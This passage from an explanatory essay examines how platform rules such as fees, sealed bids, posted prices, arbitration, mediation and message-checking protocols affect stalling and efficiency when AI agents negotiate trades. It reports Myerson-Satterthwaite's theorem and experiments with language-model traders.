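The fee can also favor the more patient side when both can afford it. Suppose the winner collects its extra $20 over the length of the contract, while the fee is due now. The foundry can borrow cheaply and values that $20 at $19 today, but the pump maker values it at $15. If each side has a 5 percent chance of being inflexible and the fee is the only cost of waiting, the pump maker would concede at the start of a war of attrition 47 percent of the time.

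A fee also makes useful discussion more expensive. If two agents need four rounds to find the right quantity, charging them from the first round may push them into a worse contract. A platform could leave the first few rounds free, as Tabacof and Joglekar did when they trained their selling agents.

When an offer shrinks over time, the side that refuses it loses by waiting. The foundry could announce a price that rises every week, so that the pump maker gains less the longer it waits. Fanning and Wolitzky describe the schedule that secures the best guaranteed share in Wolitzky's model, where a bargainer may become committed to whatever it announces. If the chance of becoming committed is 1 in 10 and payoffs lose value at a rate of 10 percent a week, the foundry should open at about $72, ask $78 after four weeks and reach $100 after twelve. These increases exactly compensate the foundry for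 waiting, so it would lose by any delay if the price rose more slowly. If the price rose faster, the pump maker might not become convinced in time that the foundry was committed, and the talks could end in an impasse. In Gneezy and colleagues' game, by contrast, offers could only improve, which gave responders a reason to refuse.

Escalation to a human can also reward stalling if the human has more freedom to concede than the agent. Suppose the pump maker's agent can pay up to $80, but after five rounds without a deal the case goes to a manager who can pay $85. The manager takes a week to reply, which reduces the value of the foundry's gain by a tenth. The foundry gains $20 if it accepts $80 now. If it waits, it gains $25 a week later, which is worth $22.50 today, so it should refuse $80 until the manager takes over. If the manager can pay no more than $82.22, the foundry has no reason to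 wait.

Escalation should work better against the failures in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations, where the agents often had good offers available when time ran out. The platform could alert a person shortly before the deadline, in time to accept the last offer.

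## Can trading rules remove the reason to stall?

Deadlines and fees make waiting riskier or more expensive, but the two sides still haggle. A platform could replace the haggling with a single round. For example, the pump maker and the foundry could each submit one sealed price and trade only if the pump maker's is at least as high as the foundry's. Neither could stall, but the pump maker could still bid too low or the foundry ask too much, so some worthwhile deals would fail.

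### Why every voluntary rule loses something

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that, in a wide range of cases, no rule can avoid such losses entirely. In these cases, a buyer and a seller consider trading one item. Each knows what the item is worth to itself and sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The two draws are independent, and every value in each range is possible. The ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile. Both sides are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain.

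The theorem shows that no trading rule that is voluntary and needs no subsidy can make every worthwhile trade happen. A rule is voluntary if neither side expects to lose by taking part once it knows its own value.

The difficulty is that a rule has to make honesty worthwhile for both traders. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two traded whenever the value exceeded the cost, their combined gain would average 1/6. But a buyer with a high value will admit it only if doing so is at least as profitable as claiming a lower one. A rule that makes every worthwhile trade happen therefore has to give the buyer an average gain of at least 1/6, and the seller needs the same for the same reason. Together they need 1/3, twice what the trades create, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

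The theorem covers haggling and mediated talks as well as auctions. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a coordinator could ask each side for its value in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither side would gain by lying to the coordinator, because it could then have gained in the original procedure by acting as if the lie were true, and the original would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to check procedures in which both sides report honestly. The theorem also covers delay if both sides discount at the same rate, because a deal that has lost half its value by the time they sign is worth the same to them as a 50% chance of signing immediately, so a rule can replace delay with lost trades but can't eliminate both.

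Under some conditions, a fixed price makes every worthwhile trade happen. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value can only be 0 or 3, a price of 2 does this. A fixed price also works if the buyer's value is certain to exceed the seller's cost and someone knows a price between the two.

### Sealed bids, posted prices and haggling

In the sealed-bid double auction, the buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100. In one equilibrium, the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus $8.33. A seller with a cost of $50 asks $58.33. A buyer with a value of $80 bids $61.67, and they trade at $60. A buyer with a value of $70 bids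 only $55, so there is no trade, although both could have gained from one.

With these bids, the two sides trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. They miss 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. The average gain is about 84 percent of the maximum (9/64 out of 1/6 on the scale from 0 to 1). Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary, unsubsidized procedure does better in this example. The auction also has worse equilibria, including one in which both sides make impossible demands and never trade.

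A posted price is simpler. A third party sets a price, and the two sides trade if both accept it. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) calculates that a price in the middle of the range realizes 75 percent of the possible gains. It also proves that when the buyer's and seller's values are drawn from the same distribution, the average value is the best price to post and secures at least half of the possible gains. Each side does best by accepting any price that brings it a gain, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

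| Procedure | Worthwhile trades that happen | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction, best equilibrium | 56% | 84% |
| Posted price in the middle | 50% | 75% |
| One final offer by the seller | 50% | 75% |
| Open-ended haggling, as in Cramton's model | 100%, many of them late | At most 84%, after the cost of waiting |

The loss can be larger when values follow other patterns. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule always captures at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it captures barely more than half.

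Real bargaining seems to waste more of the possible gains than the theorem requires. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 negotiations between professional traders of used cars in the United States. About 35 percent failed, and in more than half of the failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These failures cost 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains. The best voluntary rule would have lost only about $9 to $59 per negotiation, and the actual bargaining lost at least $223 more than that. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* mentions the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest agents left some gains unrealized. Larsen's result is a reason not to attribute all of that shortfall to the theorem.

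Larsen's benchmark is hard to use in practice because whoever designs the best rule has to know how both sides' values are distributed, and the two sides need accurate beliefs about each other.

A sealed-bid rule also has to be final. The seller who asked $58.33 and the buyer who bid $55 can work out each other's values from those figures and see that a deal would gain them $20. They would want to try again, and if they had expected a second chance, they would have made tougher bids the first time. The same problem weakens contracts meant to protect an investment. A platform could reduce the temptation to try again by announcing that there was no deal without revealing the bids.

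### How language models trade under market rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models trade under five sets of rules. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The maximum total surplus is 120, from three trades. In the call market, all agents submitted sealed prices, and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the continuous double auction, agents arrived one at a time and could accept a standing offer, post one or pass. The table shows the percentage of the surplus that each model's markets realized.

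| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2 | 92.3 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 89.1 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices | 74.8 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 85.8 | 68.0 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Random pairs, one sealed price each | 57.1 | 54.4 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

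Chupilkin calls the last rule bilateral bargaining, but the pairs couldn't haggle, so the low figure doesn't show that haggling is worse than a market. Random pairing also explains part of the shortfall, because even if every agent had named its true value or cost, random pairs would have realized only about 101 of the 120 on average. The agents realized 68, about two thirds of that.

Posted prices produced about half the efficient number of trades. Buyers all chose a seller at the same time, so several may have picked the same cheap one. The side that posted prices also got the smaller share of the surplus. Buyers got 84 percent when sellers posted prices and 14 percent when buyers did.

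Agents can still hold out in a continuous auction, and newer models did. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers who should make six trades per round at about $2. Agents usually improved on the standing offer by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed, and the round often ended first. They averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round and realized 36 to 67 percent of the surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted wider gaps and realized 58 to 83 percent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, with 79 to 91 percent. Smith's human traders made five to seven trades per round, at prices much closer to $2.

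GPT-5.4's agents passed up profitable offers to try for another cent, which can look like stalling. Their opening offers suggest a habit of small steps more than a plan to wear anyone down. When the other side of the market had made the first offer, they almost always opened at their own reservation price, which leaves no profit, so they were not consistently greedy. The agents also had no discount factor, and their instructions mentioned a limit on orders without giving the number.

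An exchange could require a larger minimum improvement, such as ten cents. Closing a one-dollar gap would then take at most ten offers instead of a hundred. Struski and colleagues did not test this.

Sealed bids prevent this kind of inching. In the auction in *Who Should Know What?*, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, and the prompt states that this is the only round. An agent can still shade its price, but it cannot gain by waiting.

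### What arbitration does to the value of waiting

When two parties need a deal with each other and can't use a market, they can let an outsider end the dispute. In final-offer arbitration, which baseball uses for salary disputes, each side submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two.

Suppose the pump maker and the foundry both think the arbitrator's fair price is equally likely to be anywhere from $70 to $90 a housing, and that the arbitrator will choose whichever firm's figure is closer to it. The foundry does best to submit $90 and the pump maker $70, because a more moderate figure would not win often enough to make up for the worse price. Each figure wins half the time, so the expected price is $80. If the hearing is a week away and waiting reduces each firm's gain by a tenth, from $20 to $18 a housing, both would rather settle now at any price between $78 and $82.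 Holding out for $90 no longer pays, because the other side can wait for the hearing instead of giving in.

The arrangement fails if both sides are too confident. If the foundry expects the arbitrator to award $85 and the pump maker expects $75, the foundry won't settle for less than $82.50 and the pump maker won't pay more than $77.50, so both wait. An arbitrator who splits the difference also gives each firm a reason to make extreme demands, because every extra dollar it demands moves the price 50 cents in its favor.

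Binding arbitration can avoid the loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem only because the parties can't refuse the result. An arbitrator who doesn't know the foundry's true cost may impose a price below it.

Ekmekci and Zhang note that Major League Baseball has used arbitration since the 1970s and the National Hockey League since the 1990s, and that more than 95 percent of hockey cases settle before the hearing. That settlement rate fits the idea that arbitration encourages settlement, but it doesn't show that the parties settle early, since they may wait until the hearing is close.

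### Why a mediator may not end a deadlock

A mediator can only recommend terms, but can keep each side's answers confidential. This seems useful in a war of attrition, where a firm that openly proposes a compromise reveals that it is flexible. Suppose the foundry insists on $84 and the pump maker on $76, and each has a 5 percent chance of being truly inflexible. A mediator privately asks both whether they would accept $80, and announces a deal only if both agree.

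If all flexible firms said yes, a refusal could come only from an inflexible one. So if a flexible foundry said no, a pump maker that had said yes would conclude from the lack of a deal that the foundry was inflexible, and would concede at $84. The foundry would gain $24 instead of $20, so it should refuse, and the pump maker should refuse for the same reason. Keeping the answers secret protects a firm that says yes only until the mediator reports failure. A recommendation works better when the two sides can't resume the old contest afterward.

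Mediation can still help two parties who want to find out whether their limits overlap. Principals might be more willing to disclose their limits to a program that compares them and then deletes them, but they would have to trust whoever runs it.

### When the right to an ultimatum hurts its holder

An ultimatum rule gives one side the right to make a final offer, which the other side must accept or refuse. If the other side believes the offer is final, it has no reason to wait. However, some deals fail, and the side making the offer can take most of the gain, as the AI buyers did in Yao and colleagues' hold-up games. If the offer isn't final, the other side should refuse it and wait for a better one.

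Ekmekci and Zhang study a different kind of ultimatum, the right to force a ruling by a court or arbitrator. A side that has this right but doesn't use it starts to look as though it has no evidence.

The right to force a ruling can therefore make its holder worse off. Suppose that both firms lose value at a rate of 10 percent a week, that each can choose among many possible demands, and that bargainers with evidence are very rare. If neither firm had the right, they would share the surplus about equally. If only the foundry has it, and evidence takes two weeks to collect on average, the foundry bargains as if it lost value at a rate of 50 percent a week, and its share falls to about one sixth.

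An AI agent that can assemble its evidence in minutes would come under suspicion sooner if it didn't ask for arbitration. A contract could prevent this by sending every unresolved dispute to arbitration on a fixed date, so that neither side reveals anything by not asking.

### When a rival can take the deal

Stalling works best on a partner who has no alternative. Suppose a second foundry can make the valve housing for $62, and the pump maker's agent asks both foundries for prices. If the first foundry holds out for $90, the second can take the order at any price above $62. Competition should push the price down to about $62, where the first foundry still gains $2 by selling at once and nothing by waiting. Cramton describes a model by Robert Wilson with many buyers and sellers, in which competition alone gives them a reason to hurry, even if delay costs nothing.

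More traders also make it easier to design a good rule. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) describes an auction by Preston McAfee that gives up only the least valuable trade. With Chupilkin's values, the auction would exclude the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 and use their bids as prices, so the two remaining buyers would each pay 70 and the two remaining sellers would each receive 65. No one who trades can get a better price by bidding dishonestly. The trades would produce 115 of the possible 120 in gains, including 10 that the platform keeps.

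Competition among foundries discourages only the foundries from stalling. The pump maker can still stall unless other buyers want the same furnace time. Rivals also stop mattering once a foundry has bought a mould that fits no other customer's part.

The agents must also compare the rivals. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, most customers' agents contacted only a few businesses and favored the first proposal they received. This protects a customer from delay but weakens competition between sellers. A platform could collect proposals for ten seconds and show them all at once in random order, so a business would gain nothing by answering first. Bansal and colleagues did not test such a rule.

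### Can a protocol check the negotiation?

Agents from different companies need a common format for their messages. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which more than 150 organizations have adopted, provides one. It determines how agents exchange messages but has no rules for fair or efficient bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding such rules.

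Their bargaining format lets an agent make an offer, accept one, or reject one and leave. Each offer must include its turn number and the deadline, which nobody can change once talks begin. A program between the two agents checks every message and returns any that break a rule. In their sealed-bid auction format, bidders first submit a coded version of their bids so that they can't change them later.

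Albayaydh and Zhao tested the bargaining format on two fairly small Llama models, with 30 negotiations in each condition. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other good. Their combined value is highest when each takes all of its preferred good, and splitting both goods evenly yields only 75 percent of that.

| Model | Condition | Deals | Share of possible value, in completed deals | Standard deviation (points) |
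|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format only | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format only | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The improvement in the number of deals is smaller than it looks. When Albayaydh and Zhao read Llama 3.1's three failed conversations, they found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. Neither model came close to the best division.

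The experiment also doesn't show whether the rules reduce stalling. Albayaydh and Zhao planned to measure how many turns agreement took but published no figures. One of their rules could even favor a stubborn agent. The rule, which is meant to catch confused concessions, bars an agent from lowering its demand twice in a row without giving a reason. But an agent that repeats the same demand until the deadline breaks no rule. A platform could instead require every new offer to concede something, but agents would then have a reason to open with extreme demands.

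In the auction test, three bidders valued an item at 90, 65 and 40, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy under this rule, whatever the others do. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models. When its value was 90, Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. A firm that changes its agent's model may change how the agent responds to the same rule, even if the outcomes look the same at first.

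### Who could impose these rules?

Two principals can agree on a procedure themselves, and it helps to do so before they learn their own values. The theorem assumes that each side already knows its value when it decides whether to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found rules that make every worthwhile trade happen without a subsidy, as long as the parties can't leave after learning their values.

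Suppose the pump maker and the foundry sign such an agreement for a year of orders, with costs and values equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each firm can expect to gain about $8.33 per order, compared with $7.03 in the double auction. But when the pump maker values an order at less than about $41, it expects to lose money on that order, so the contract must prevent it from skipping such orders. Both firms also need to know how costs and values are distributed, which is easy to assume in a model but harder to establish in practice.

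A platform can impose sealed bids, minimum steps, posted prices or message checks on everyone who trades there, and these rules have the most evidence behind them. Laboratory subjects have traded in continuous double auctions since Smith's experiment, and Kang and Vondrák cite an estimate that dark pools, private trading venues that often use a fixed price, handle about 15 percent of US stock trading. Language models have traded under several of these rules, with the mixed results described above. Arbitration and mediation between AI agents appear to be untested.

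The platform may itself profit from restricting trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite also work out the rules a profit-seeking broker would choose. In the example with values from $0 to $100, the broker would allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least $50. This rule would realize only half of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent in the double auction, and the broker would keep part of that half.

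A regulator could limit such fees or require platforms to show competing offers together. It could also subsidize trade so that every worthwhile deal happens, but in this example the subsidy would equal the entire gain from trade. Arbitration clauses need more scrutiny because a powerful principal can impose them on a weaker one. Ekmekci and Zhang cite a finding that 15 of the 20 largest US credit card issuers include these clauses in consumer contracts. A regulator could instead make arbitration compulsory for both sides, which would stop either from holding out forever but could force a firm into a deal that loses money.
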